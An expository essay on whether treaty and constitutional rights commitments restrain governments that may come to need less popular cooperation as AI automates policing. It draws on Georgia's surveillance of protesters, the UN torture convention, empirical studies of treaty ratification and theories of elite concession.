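# Do rights commitments constrain powerful actors who no longer need popular cooperation?

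## What a rights commitment is and how rulers depend on the ruled

A rights commitment is a public, formal promise to respect certain rights. Governments make such promises to one another in treaties and to their own people in constitutions. Every member of the United Nations has made some, including governments that jail their critics, and scholars of law and politics have long argued over whether the promises change what governments do. Much of the argument depends on the fact that nobody can rule alone. Rulers need people to pay taxes, staff offices and make arrests, and people who can stop doing these things have some power over them. Artificial intelligence may let governments do more of this work with fewer people. If so, governments that kept a promise because they needed their people could lose that reason to keep it, even if its wording stays the same.

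The question is close to practical in Georgia, in the Caucasus. The country joined the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) in 1994. Since late 2024 people have gathered every evening in Tbilisi to protest against the government. Kokaia (2026) reports in *AlgorithmWatch* that the interior ministry has bought Polyface, a facial recognition system, from the Moscow company Papillon since 2013. In June 2026, *Wie russische Überwachungssoftware die georgische Zivilgesellschaft unterdrückt* (Beridze 2026) reported that the government had broken the protest movement with physical force, facial recognition and a network of AI-supported cameras. A Tbilisi court had just sentenced one activist, Zurab Menteshashvili, to nine months in prison for joining a peaceful protest (Human Rights Watch, *Georgia Jails Activist for Peaceful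 Protest*, 2026). "Broken" may be too strong, since protesters were still meeting outside parliament in early December, on day 736 by the count of the news site Кавказский Узел (2026), in *Активисты у парламента раскритиковали качество ремонта проспекта Руставели*.

The Georgian state still relies on people for this work. Officers used the force and a judge passed the sentence. If cameras instead identified the demonstrators, software drew up the charges, and a small, well-paid unit did the rest, the government would still have the same duties under the Convention, but what would make it fulfil them?

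### How governments make the promise

The general rules for treaties come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. For most rights treaties, a state that has signed must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it accepts the treaty as binding law only when it ratifies. A state that joins without having signed, as Georgia did, "accedes", which has the same effect as ratifying. The state must then carry out the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Companies cannot join, so Papillon has promised Georgians nothing under the torture convention.

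A state may also attach reservations, which exclude or modify particular provisions for that state, unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat its purpose. By 1994, 46 of the 127 parties to the main treaty on civil and political rights had made a total of 150 reservations, according to *CCPR General Comment No. 24* (1994) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty.

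The UN's human rights office recognises nine core human rights treaties, which cover more than 300 rights. In *Drivers of compliance with international human rights treaties*, an evidence review for the British government, Hicks (2021) reported that 80 percent of UN members had ratified at least four. The torture convention had 173 parties in 2024, according to UN records. It defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone deliberately inflicts, for example to get a confession, punish or intimidate, when a public official takes part, consents or acquiesces. Parties must make torture a crime, investigate it and compensate victims. War, emergencies and orders from a superior do not excuse it.

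The Committee against Torture, a body of ten independent experts, monitors compliance with the torture convention. Governments that have joined the convention elect the committee's members. They also report to it on their own conduct within a year of joining and every four years after that, and the committee comments on the reports. When it receives reliable information that a state tortures systematically, it can open a confidential inquiry, but its members may visit the country only if the government agrees. A government can opt out of the inquiry procedure when it ratifies. The committee can consider complaints from individuals or other states only against governments that have separately agreed to such complaints. An optional United Nations protocol adds a subcommittee that visits places of detention. None of the expert bodies that monitor the core human rights treaties can enforce its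 recommendations. Any party can leave the torture convention on a year's notice, although it remains responsible for what it did before leaving.

A constitution, by contrast, makes promises to people inside the country. Where its rights are enforceable, local judges apply them, but the judges rely on others to carry out their orders. Constitutional and international rights overlap a good deal. Hicks cites work by Ginsburg and colleagues, who compared the world's constitutions and found that international rights documents had strongly shaped the rights those constitutions list. She also cites the legal scholar Eric Posner's reply that many of the countries do not respect the rights in their own constitutions.

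### Why other governments rarely retaliate

Countries can enforce trade agreements by retaliating. If one country breaks a deal by taxing imported steel, its partner can tax that country's wheat, and the wheat farmers will complain to their own government. Human rights treaties give prisoners no such protection. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, the legal scholar Hathaway (2002) pointed out that a government's actions against its own citizens do not directly threaten or harm other states, so other states have little incentive to police them. Retaliation in kind would also be absurd, because a government would have to torture its own people in response to torture abroad.

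The same position holds in law. A serious breach of a treaty normally lets the other parties suspend it, but the United Nations rules on treaties exempt provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. The UN Human Rights Committee wrote that rights treaties "are not a web of inter-State exchanges of mutual obligations". They give rights to individuals, and reciprocity between states has almost no place in them.

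Other states can still have a legal say. Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, a period of alleged mass torture and killing, and then took refuge in Senegal. Belgium, where some complainants were citizens, asked Senegal to prosecute or extradite him. In 2009 it sued Senegal at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 20 July 2012* (2012), the judges held that every party to the torture convention has a legal interest in every other party's compliance. Belgium could therefore sue without showing any special injury, and it won.

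It is doubtful that this adds much to the pressure on a sitting ruler. The judgment came more than 21 years after Habré lost power and concerned Senegal's failure to pursue him, so it can have done little for people imprisoned in Chad in 1985. States can also opt out of the court's role under the Convention when they join. Above all, a legal interest allows a government to sue but gives it no reason to do so. Outside penalties for abuse exist, such as the loss of trade preferences that some governments tie to rights, but somebody has to decide to impose them each time.

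### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance means behaviour that matches what a commitment requires, whatever the reason. Effectiveness means the difference between what the government does and what it would have done without the commitment. Hathaway makes much the same distinction and adds that compliance comes in degrees, since driving forty miles an hour over the speed limit is different from driving ten over.

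A government can comply with a treaty that has no effect on it. For example, a country whose police have tortured nobody for fifty years can ratify the torture convention and comply perfectly by continuing as before.

Conversely, a treaty can change what a state does while the state continues to violate it. Senegal comes close to a real example. In 2006 the Committee against Torture found that Senegal had not given its courts the power over foreign torture cases that the Convention requires. Senegal rewrote its criminal law in 2007 and amended its constitution in 2008, apparently because of the Convention and pressure from Belgium and the African Union. The ICJ still found it in breach because its authorities had never opened a proper inquiry into the facts. To take a hypothetical case, if ratification led officers who tortured 1,000 detainees a year to torture 400, the state would still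 be in flagrant breach, but 600 fewer people would be tortured each year.

Compliance is hard to observe because torturers hide what they do. Effectiveness is even harder to measure because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the commitment, which statistical studies of treaties try to estimate.

New policing technology could give governments less reason to beat demonstrators, because they could recognise each one on camera and send a fine instead. A government's record under the torture convention might well improve as a result, without the convention having caused the improvement, while the freedom to protest shrank.

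### What rulers need from the population

Popular cooperation is what rulers need from the people they rule. It comes in several kinds, and different people supply each.

| What the ruler needs | Who supplies it | How they can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and work | Taxpayers, employees, business owners | Strikes, tax evasion, emigration |
| Coercion | Soldiers, police, prison guards | Refusing orders, deserting, missing on purpose |
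| Administration | Clerks, judges, engineers, teachers | Resigning, delaying, losing the file |
| Information | Neighbours, informers, local officials | Silence, false reports |
| Votes | Electors, party workers, polling staff | Staying home, backing a rival, refusing to falsify the count |

Little of this cooperation has to be willing. A conscript who hates the government still guards the prison, and a shopkeeper who hates it still pays sales tax. Both could stop, and although they would suffer for it, so would the ruler. This gives them leverage, which is the power people have over a ruler because they can withhold cooperation or revolt.

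A group's power over a ruler also depends on its size. Because there are so many taxpayers, no single one can do much, and they need to act together before the ruler notices. Soldiers and police are few enough that a ruler can afford to pay them well and watch them closely, yet the government may fall if even a fraction of them refuse orders at a critical moment. Votes matter most where elections are honest, but a ruler who rigs an election still needs people to carry out the fraud.

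### A simple inequality

It helps to put the pressures on a ruler into one line. A ruler respects a right when

M + A + E + I ≥ G

where

- G is what the ruler gains by violating the right;
- M is the cost of popular resistance, such as strikes, protests, lost votes or revolt;
- A is the cost of agents refusing orders, the agents being the police, soldiers and officials who would have to carry out the violation;
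- E is the penalties from abroad or from courts;
- I is the ruler's own scruples.

Each loss is weighted by its probability, so a small chance of revolution may count as much as a certain strike. Nobody can measure these losses in common units, and the figures that follow are only illustrative.

Suppose G is 10, M is 6, A is 3, and E and I are 1 each. The left side is 6 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11, slightly more than 10, so the right holds. If machines took over enough of the work in the table, M and A might halve. The sum would then be 3 + 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 6.5, and the right would fail unless E and I together rose from 2 to 5.5, nearly triple. A much smaller fall in M and A would also be enough. With E and I still at 2 together, the right fails once M and A together drop from 9 to below 8, a fall of about a ninth.

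The arithmetic assumes that G is fixed, but it may not be. A ruler who no longer fears the crowd has less to gain from crushing it, and if G fell to 6 along with the rest, 6.5 would still be enough. But rulers also violate rights for other reasons, such as taking land or settling scores, and those gains need not shrink. The terms on the left also depend on one another. A court's ruling belongs under E, but it has no effect on the ruler unless officials carry it out, and foreign governments often learn of torture from local lawyers and journalists, so E may fall when M and A do.

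The rights commitment has no letter of its own and can matter only by changing the others. The United Nations torture convention, for example, rules out superior orders as an excuse and requires states to teach the prohibition to police and guards. These provisions affect A, but only where a person has to carry out the order. Reports and complaints mostly affect E. A commitment is effective when it changes whether the ruler violates the right. Suppose it supplies 2 of the original 11 points. Without it the sum would be 9 and the ruler would violate the right, so the commitment is effective. Once M and A have halved, the ruler violates the right with or without it.

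Scholars hold three views about which terms matter most. The first is that rights last only while people have leverage, so M and A account for nearly all of the constraint and the promise only reflects the balance of power. The second is that commitments work by helping people organise, so a treaty or constitution makes M larger than scattered grievances would. The third is that commitments can bind without popular pressure, because courts, foreign governments, professional habits and sincere belief can restrain a ruler even when the population cannot.

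## What happens to rights after a government ratifies a treaty

If rights last only while people have leverage, ratifying a treaty should change little by itself, but if commitments help people organise or bind rulers in some other way, it should make a difference in at least some countries. Since the late 1990s, scholars have looked for an effect by comparing when governments ratified treaties with yearly scores for how those governments treat people. Their findings range from modest improvement to harm. They differ so widely mainly because governments choose whether and when to ratify, and because the yearly scores depend on what outside monitors can find out.

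### Early studies found little improvement

Keith (1999), in *The United Nations International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, followed 178 countries from 1976 to 1993 to see whether joining the main treaty on civil and political rights changed their behaviour. She used Freedom House's two ratings, for political rights and civil liberties, and two scales of physical integrity rights, meaning protection from torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment by the state. One scale drew on US State Department reports and the other on Amnesty International's.

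Keith found that countries inside the treaty had different records from countries outside it on some measures. But the same countries behaved no differently after joining than before. When she controlled for other influences on repression, the treaty's apparent effect disappeared, as did that of the optional protocol, which lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. The simplest explanation is that the countries that joined were already different, and that joining did not change them.

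Hathaway widened the test to 166 countries, nearly forty years and five areas: genocide, torture, fair and public trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. In the raw figures, ratifiers scored better than non-ratifiers, though violations were common among ratifiers too. After she allowed for economic development, war and democracy, ratifiers quite often scored worse than expected. She found no treaty whose ratifiers reliably did better and several whose ratifiers seemed to do worse. Among full democracies, however, those that ratified had better practices.

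Hathaway wrote that abusive governments might be more eager to ratify, or that monitors might know more about the governments that have, so she did not conclude that treaties cause abuse. But she thought treaties could sometimes do harm, because ratifying one announces a government's position to the world as well as binding it. If outsiders reward the announcement and hardly check the conduct, a ruler can collect the reward and carry on as before.

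A government criticized for beatings in its prisons could prosecute the guards and let inspectors in, or it could ratify the torture convention, which is much easier. If critics then ease the pressure, the prisoners are worse off than if there had been no convention to sign. Hathaway contrasted this with an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions. Outsiders can easily check whether a country complies with that rule, and the political scientist Beth Simmons had found that it significantly changed governments' behavior.

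Hathaway's explanation holds only if governments gain something by ratifying, which is doubtful. Nielsen and Simmons, cited in Hollyer and Rosendorff's *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?* (2012), found almost no evidence that governments get extra tangible or intangible rewards after ratifying. This weakens Hathaway's explanation but doesn't refute it, because a government might gain by escaping an impending penalty, and nobody would record that as a reward.

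Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found equally gloomy results for ratification using data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state every year from 1, for terror that reaches the whole population, to 5, for rare repression. They tried to predict this score from how many of six core treaties the state had ratified, along with its score the year before, wealth, trade, population and level of democracy.

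States that had ratified more treaties tended to have slightly worse rights scores. In the statistical model, each treaty had a weight of −0.069, while each step in the previous year's score had a weight of 1.46. Ratifying all six treaties therefore had a combined weight of about −0.41, less than a third the size of the weight for a single step in the previous year's score. When the treaties were tested separately, five of the six had a statistically significant negative link with respect for rights, meaning a link too large to attribute easily to chance. The treaty against racial discrimination had no clear link either way.

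Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six treaties by 1992, but its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggested that ratification can even shield a government, because it looks legitimate and outsiders find it harder to press it to do more.

They did find that states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations had better scores, and they argued that activists can use an empty promise to put pressure on the government that made it. This is weak evidence that ratification itself improves rights because, as they acknowledged, such organisations also influence many countries that have not ratified. Governments that let their citizens join hundreds of these organisations may also be less repressive to begin with.

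### Why governments that torture sign the torture convention

A treaty that has no effect can appear to work or fail because the states that ratify it already differ from those that do not. This is called a selection effect. For example, police in one country might torture 1,000 people a year and police in another 100, whether or not either country ratifies. The treaty will look like a great success if only the second country ratifies, but if only the first does, the ratifier will look ten times as brutal as the other country.

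Comparing each country with its own past solves the problem in this example because neither number changes. It does not help when something else changes at the same time as ratification. A new government might close the secret prisons and ratify the convention in the same month, and a researcher who saw only the dates would credit the convention for the closures.

Differences between countries that ratify treaties and those that don't can make treaties look more effective than they are, or make them look harmful. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, cited in Chilton and Posner's *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018), expect treaties to look too effective in most cases, because the countries most likely to comply anyway are also the most likely to join. Among dictatorships, these differences may well make treaties look harmful instead.

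Hollyer and Rosendorff looked at autocracies in 113 countries in the years before they ratified. On one common index, rulers who would later ratify the torture convention already tortured more than rulers who would not. In earlier work, they had found that future signatories were roughly 15 percent more likely to get the worst score, for frequent torture. On a broader index of repression, however, the difference for the torture convention was small enough to be due to chance. Goodliffe and Hawkins, using another index, found that past torture made no difference to whether states joined.

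In Hollyer and Rosendorff's summary, James Vreeland argues that opposition parties in dictatorships lead to both torture and the signing of the convention against it. A dictator who tolerates opposition parties has to tolerate some criticism, but some critics will go further than the dictator allows, and the police torture them. The same parties press the government to join rights treaties, so torture and ratification rise together without either causing the other. If Vreeland is right, a dictatorship with little torture and no treaty may be no better to live in, because people there may be too frightened to test the limits.

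In Hollyer and Rosendorff's darker explanation, ratifying the torture convention signals to the opposition that a ruler intends to stay in power. The convention makes it harder for a deposed ruler to retire comfortably abroad, because other countries can prosecute torturers who enter their territory. A ruler who is confident of staying has less to fear from this than one who might be deposed, so the signal is credible. If the opposition backs down as a result, ratification has lowered M, the cost of popular resistance.

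Autocrats who ratify rights treaties tend to stay in office longer. Hollyer and Rosendorff estimated that about 15 in 100 autocrats who had ratified none of twenty rights instruments would lose office in their fifth year, compared with 9 in 100 of those who had ratified half. Signalling might explain the gap, or desperation might, since a ruler with no safe exile has more reason to fight for office. Or perhaps tough rulers both sign treaties and survive, in which case the treaties don't cause their longer tenure.

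A weakness of the signalling explanation is that signing a treaty shows a ruler's toughness only if the penalty for breaking it is real. Hollyer and Rosendorff themselves note that states rarely punish one another for breaking these treaties. A ruler who expected to fare like Hissène Habré of Chad could sign at little risk, and the opposition would learn little from the signature. Chad joined the torture convention in 1995 under Idriss Déby, who had responded to repeated coup attempts with large-scale torture.

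Hollyer and Rosendorff found that torture fell slightly in autocracies after they signed, compared with autocracies that did not sign. They add that the signatories may not have improved, because the others may have got worse. Daniel Hill, whose study they also describe, tried to remove selection effects by matching ratifiers with non-ratifiers of similar size, income and human rights history. Countries that had ratified the torture convention or the main treaty on civil and political rights then showed less respect for physical integrity rights than their matches did. But researchers can match countries only on recorded characteristics, and no dataset measures how determined a ruler is to stay in power.

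### Whether monitors have become stricter

Most of these studies drew their scores from the same few sources. Researchers score each country by reading the yearly reports that the US State Department and Amnesty International publish on how governments behave. Christopher Fariss, a political scientist, argued that the scores are misleading because the reports now apply stricter standards. According to a Journalist's Resource summary of his earlier work, monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more kinds of acts as abuse.

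A simplified version of the argument treats each score as a subtraction:

recorded score = actual respect for rights − strictness of the monitors

Suppose a government's actual respect for rights rises from 4 to 6 over thirty years, while the strictness of the scoring rises from 0 to 2. The recorded score is 4 − 0 = 4 at the start and 6 − 2 = 4 at the end, so it doesn't reflect the improvement.

Stricter monitoring also distorts comparisons between ratifiers and non-ratifiers. Countries almost never leave a rights treaty, so a country's years as a member almost always come after its years outside the treaty, when monitors missed more abuses. Membership will therefore tend to coincide with harsher scores, even if the treaty does no harm. This could explain some of the worse scores that Hathaway and others found.

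To correct for changing standards, Fariss combined thirteen indicators. Some record events such as genocides and mass killings, which he assumed researchers count in much the same way regardless of the decade. The others are ratings that coders assign from yearly reports. His statistical model keeps the standard for recording events constant and lets the standard behind the ratings change from year to year. If the ratings stay flat while killings decline, he infers that monitors have become stricter and adjusts the later scores upwards.

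The correction reversed the earlier finding. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss 2017) reported that countries that had ratified human rights treaties showed more respect for rights, across a variety of measures and models. This correlation does not establish that ratification caused the greater respect. In his earlier work, Fariss allowed that governments that protect rights may be more likely to ratify the torture convention, that the convention may improve their behaviour, or both.

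Cingranelli and Filippov disputed the corrected scores. In *Problems of Model Specification and Improper Data Extrapolation* (2017), they criticised how Fariss had built his model and how much he had extrapolated from limited data. In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), they replaced the real figures for torture, political imprisonment and other common abuses with random numbers. The same upward trend appeared, so the data on rare mass killings must have been producing it. When they gave all the indicators similar weight, they found no improvement.

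This matters a great deal for the torture convention, because Fariss's model would give better scores to a world with fewer genocides and just as much torture. Better scores alone would not show that police torture had declined. Fariss answered the criticism in *Are Things Really Getting Better?* (2018), which sets out ways to check whether models like his measure what they are meant to measure. The paper again found that ratification was associated with greater respect for rights.

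Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, tested whether the drift was real and where it came from. They analysed the reports with language-processing software and found substantial bias in the scores over time. They then ran an experiment on the coders who turn reports into scores and found no sign that the coders were responsible. They concluded that the bias enters earlier, when organisations monitor abuse and write it up. This supports Fariss's starting point but does not establish how large the correction should be, and whether the corrected scores show a less repressive world depends largely on its size.

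### Improvement that began before ratification

Chilton and Posner pointed out that even if Fariss is right that governments have become less repressive, treaties may not have caused any of the improvement. In Fariss's corrected scores, respect for rights started to improve in the 1970s, but governments ratified the torture convention mostly in the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s. If conditions were already improving, the years after ratification would be better than the years before it even if the treaty had no effect.

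They also noticed that Fariss's scores, which measure only physical repression, improved with ratification of all six major treaties, including the one on discrimination against women and the one on economic and social rights. There is no obvious reason why a promise of equal pay would stop police from torturing suspects. A general upward trend would explain this pattern more easily.

Chilton and Posner tested the treaties on civil and political rights, women's rights, and torture. They first plotted each country's rights scores for the ten years before and after it ratified. Scores were already improving before ratification, and the improvement did not visibly speed up afterwards.

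They then ran regressions, which estimate how much one thing varies with another after accounting for other differences. They tested seven combinations of treaties and suitable outcomes, such as torture for the torture convention and women's political rights for the women's treaty. A simple comparison showed significant improvements in five of the seven. Next they tried five models that handle trends in different ways.

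| How the model deals with trends | Significant improvements, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Includes the country's score from the year before | 3 |
| Removes fixed differences between countries and changes common to all countries in a year | 1 |
| Also removes each country's own steady trend | 1 |
| Compares yearly changes instead of levels | 0 |
| Allows effects to build up over five years | 0 |

That makes five significant improvements in 35 tests, by a fairly lenient standard of significance. If the treaties had no effect and the tests were independent, chance would produce one or two, but false positives become more common when scores and ratifications both change slowly.

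To find out how common this was, Chilton and Posner randomly reassigned the ratification years among countries, keeping the number of ratifications in each year the same. Albania, which ratified the women's treaty in 1994, might be assigned 2000. They then reran the five successful regressions with the false dates, repeated the process 1,000 times with a new shuffle each time, and checked where the real results fell among the false ones.

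In four of the five cases, random dates often produced effects as large as the real result. The exception was the link between the women's treaty and women's political rights, which was among the most extreme 10 percent of results but not the most extreme 5 percent.

Chilton and Posner had other reasons for doubt. More papers report benefits from the women's treaty than from any other, but that treaty is also one of the hardest to study. Nearly every country ratified it within a few years, so researchers have to compare the world before the 1980s with the world after. The treaty on civil and political rights allows a better test because governments joined it over several decades, and fewer papers find that it helped. Chilton and Mila Versteeg had also found no correlation between constitutional bans on torture and rates of torture, even though such bans ought to have more force at home than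 a treaty.

These are good reasons to distrust a simple correlation, but they are far from proving that ratification does nothing. Some of the models would miss a real effect. If a treaty works slowly, for example by improving police training a little each year, much of its benefit will look like the country's own trend, and a model that removes the trend will remove that benefit too. The model of yearly changes picks up only effects that appear almost at once.

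Comparisons between ratifiers and non-ratifiers also cannot detect a benefit that reaches every country equally. The torture convention might have made torture harder to defend all over the world, including in countries that never joined. If both groups improved equally as a result, the comparison would show no effect. Hathaway raised this possibility in 2002, but it is difficult to test because researchers cannot observe a world without the convention.

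Chilton and Posner also left out conditional effects, which appear only in certain kinds of country. They acknowledged this and said that more complex models might give different results. They aimed to show how easily a trend can be mistaken for a treaty effect, not to refute particular studies.

### What an average can hide

Rights treaties have had disappointing results, as have treaties on many other subjects. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) combined 224 studies of treaties on many subjects and found that only trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. For treaties on other subjects, including human rights, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve results.

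That is roughly what one would expect, since trading partners can retaliate and the UN's human rights committees cannot. But if many of the studies in the synthesis mistook a general trend for the effect of a treaty, pooling them would not correct the mistake.

Hardly anyone in this dispute argues that ratification has a large average effect on rights. Simmons is among the more hopeful scholars, but Hollyer and Rosendorff note that she calls the improvements she finds very small. Chilton and Posner think treaties would explain little of the variation in rights between countries even if they do help. Hathaway suggested that ratification may have good and bad effects that largely cancel out.

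If she is right, the average effect could be small even though the effects in some countries are large. Suppose that ratification cuts torture by 25 percent in 20 countries and raises it by 5 percent in 80 others. The average change is (20 × −25 + 80 × 5) ÷ 100 = −1, a fall of 1 percent. A researcher would probably report that the treaty did nothing, although it had spared many people torture in the first group.

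Simmons found benefits from ratification mostly in countries moving towards democracy, where people have some room to organise. Others have found benefits where legislatures can block the government. Hollyer and Rosendorff are pessimistic about dictators, but say they do not dispute Simmons's findings about young democracies.

Chilton and Posner advise caution here too. Researchers can choose among many treaties, measures of abuse and ways to group countries, and someone who tries enough combinations will eventually find one in which a useless treaty appears to work. A correlation in one group of countries is therefore weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing if there is also evidence of how the treaty had an effect there, such as lawsuits that relied on it or officials who changed a practice because of it.

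## The view that rights last only while people have leverage

A simple explanation for the small average effect of rights treaties is that governments may respect the rights their people can force them to respect, with the treaty adding almost nothing. The strongest form of this argument has two premises. The first is that rulers concede rights because they need people's work, money and service, or because they fear revolt. The second is that a written promise does not bind a ruler unless somebody can punish the ruler for breaking it. If both are true, a ruler who no longer needs or fears people can ignore written promises without revoking them.

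On this view, popular resistance (M) and disobedient agents (A) supply nearly all the restraint in the inequality M + A + E + I ≥ G, while outside penalties (E) and the ruler's scruples (I) are close to zero. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the doubt is about how close the premises are to being true.

### Madison's "parchment barriers"

James Madison, who later drafted the American Bill of Rights, did not expect much from it. In a letter, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson, 17 October 1788*, he wrote that majorities in every state had repeatedly violated "these parchment barriers", and that Virginia's bill of rights had failed whenever it conflicted with popular feeling. It expressly protected freedom of conscience, yet Madison thought the legislature would have set up an official church if most people had wanted one. He also expected that if a rebellion alarmed people enough,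 the government would suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, whatever the constitution said.

Madison thought people generally do wrong when they have both an interest in doing it and the power to do it. In a republic the majority has the power, so nobody can enforce a bill of rights against it. A king, however, commands less force than the whole nation could muster. Under a monarchy, a charter of rights gives people a common standard for judging the king's acts and "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community".

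Madison thought a charter could work very well, but only if the people's combined force exceeded the ruler's. As a signal to resist, a charter is useless if the crowd that answers it is weaker than the army. Because a king's soldiers were people, some of them might side with the crowd, a risk that a ruler with a mechanical army would not face.

Madison accepted the leverage view only in part. He thought the charter could help unite people, and that declared rights might slowly become part of national sentiment and restrain even a majority. But the charter can unite people's force only if they have some, and he called the uses of a bill of rights less essential in a republic than elsewhere.

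The powerful also seem to distrust written guarantees. In a paper on Myanmar, Fearon and Francois (2021) considered why military rulers might permit fair elections that they could lose. A common suggestion is that the rulers first give themselves a constitutional veto. Fearon and Francois argue that a veto is not enough, and that the old elite must keep actual control of sources of income that the opposition cannot seize by changing the law. If so, the generals' prisoners have even less reason to rely on a constitutional clause.

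### Why a ruler would pay for other people's freedom

Selectorate theory is the most systematic statement of the premise that rulers concede rights out of need or fear. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues built it on the assumption that leaders want to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in power. It may include close to half the population in a democracy and a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

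Leaders can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash and contracts, which only its members receive, or with public goods, which everyone enjoys. The size of the coalition determines which is cheaper. With $1 billion to spend, a ruler can give $10 million to each of 100 generals. The same sum divided among ten million voters comes to $100 each, so the ruler would probably do better to spend it on roads, courts and schools. Large coalitions get public goods because bribing every member would cost too much, not because of the constitution.

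Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, added the possibility of revolt and applied the theory to rights. They treated freedom of assembly, free speech and a free press as public goods with two effects. These freedoms raise output, and therefore tax revenue, because informed and mobile people are more productive. They also help people to organise against the government. In slightly simplified notation, the ruler's budget is

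R + T(g) ≥ pg + Wz

where

- g is the amount of public goods, including freedoms, and p is their price;
- W is the number of people in the winning coalition and z is the private reward each of them gets;
- T(g) is tax revenue, which rises with g;
- R is revenue that needs little work from the population, such as oil income or foreign aid.

A ruler who censors the press loses some tax revenue but no non-tax revenue. Censorship is therefore expensive for a ruler who depends mostly on taxes and nearly free for one who doesn't.

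In one numerical illustration, rulers with a coalition of fewer than 39 people faced no serious risk of revolt, because the population had too few freedoms to organise one. Rulers with a coalition of more than 662 were also safe, because people were fairly content. Between those sizes, revolt was a real danger, and the ruler could either cut freedoms until people were unable to organise or add public goods until they no longer wanted to revolt. Cutting freedoms was better for the ruler when the coalition was below 494. Increasing R typically made cutting freedoms attractive to rulers with larger coalitions too.

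Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found the same pattern in data on real governments. Under revolutionary pressure, governments with plenty of income that did not depend on labour tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian, while those without it tended to do the opposite.

The statistical support for the wider theory is weaker than its logic. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) mainly criticizes the technique used to separate the effect of coalition size from the effect of democracy, which left out relevant variables and so biased the results. This is a serious problem for the leverage view because countries with large coalitions also tend to have working courts, honest elections and independent newspapers. Somebody who thinks that the courts protect rights can point to the same countries as evidence.

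Later work by some of the same scholars is consistent with the theory. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, found that freedoms decline the longer a leader stays in power, although coalition size mattered more. A country's constitution can stay the same while this happens.

### Why elites gave away the vote

In nineteenth-century Britain, rich men who controlled Parliament extended the vote to poorer men who were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did so to prevent a revolution, and that they had to extend the vote because nobody would have believed a smaller promise.

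The disbelief arises because popular power comes and goes. *Our Argument* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006) distinguishes power that institutions assign, such as the right to vote, from power that a group has because of what it can do by force. Citizens without the vote have only the second kind, and they have it rarely, because they must organise, build momentum and face an army that cannot or will not stop them, all at the same time. When the moment passes, the elite has no further reason to make concessions. J. R. Stephens, a leader of the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in Britain, said that universal suffrage meant a good coat, a good roof and a good dinner for every working man. Demanding these things directly would have secured them only temporarily.

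Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose that elites pay citizens 10 in any year when revolt is possible and nothing in other years, and that 10 is the most they can pay in one year. A revolt is worth 30 to the citizens, after subtracting the damage it does. The discount factor is 0.9, meaning that people value 10 next year as much as 9 now. A payment of 10 in every future year is then worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to 90. If p is the chance that revolt will be possible in any given later year, the elites' promise is worth

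10 + 90p

When p is 0.5, this comes to 10 + 45 = 55, which is more than 30, so the citizens accept the money and don't revolt. When p is 0.1, it comes to 10 + 9 = 19, so they revolt. The promise no longer prevents a revolt when p falls below 2/9, or about 0.22.

To prevent the revolt, the elites have to give the citizens something that lasts into the quiet years. If citizens have the vote, they can award themselves 10 every year, which is worth 10 + 90 = 100. Elites would much rather pay 19 than 100, but 19 is not enough to prevent the revolt. They could promise to keep paying in the quiet years, but the citizens would have reason to doubt them. In the original model, a promise is enough under a wider range of conditions if each side can respond to the other's past conduct, but it still fails when threats are rare.

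Oddly, this implies that citizens who can often threaten revolt may get only promises, while those who rarely can may get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe and a strong labour movement. Bismarck's government gave workers welfare programmes, and the country became a full democracy only after its defeat in 1918. Britain and France, where workers had weaker parties and unions, extended the vote earlier.

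### How well the history fits

The timing of Britain's reforms fits the argument fairly well. Parliament passed the Reform Act of 1832 after two decades of unrest, from the Luddite riots of 1811–16 to the Swing riots of 1830. Earl Grey, the prime minister, opposed universal suffrage and said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the 1850s, when the country was quieter, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote further, but the House of Commons saw no need. An economic slump and riots in Hyde Park preceded the Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. In Sweden, the conservatives stopped opposing a wider vote in November 1918, during revolution in Germany and protests at home.

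A rival explanation is that elites came to believe in political equality. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that people all over Europe had been reading Rousseau and Paine since early in the century, so it is hard to see why these ideas would have persuaded Swedish and German elites so much later than British and French ones. Another possibility is that parties extended the vote to win elections. If so, the British Conservatives miscalculated, because they passed the 1867 reform and lost the 1868 election. Ideas can spread slowly and politicians do miscalculate, so neither reply is decisive, but the riots explain the timing better.

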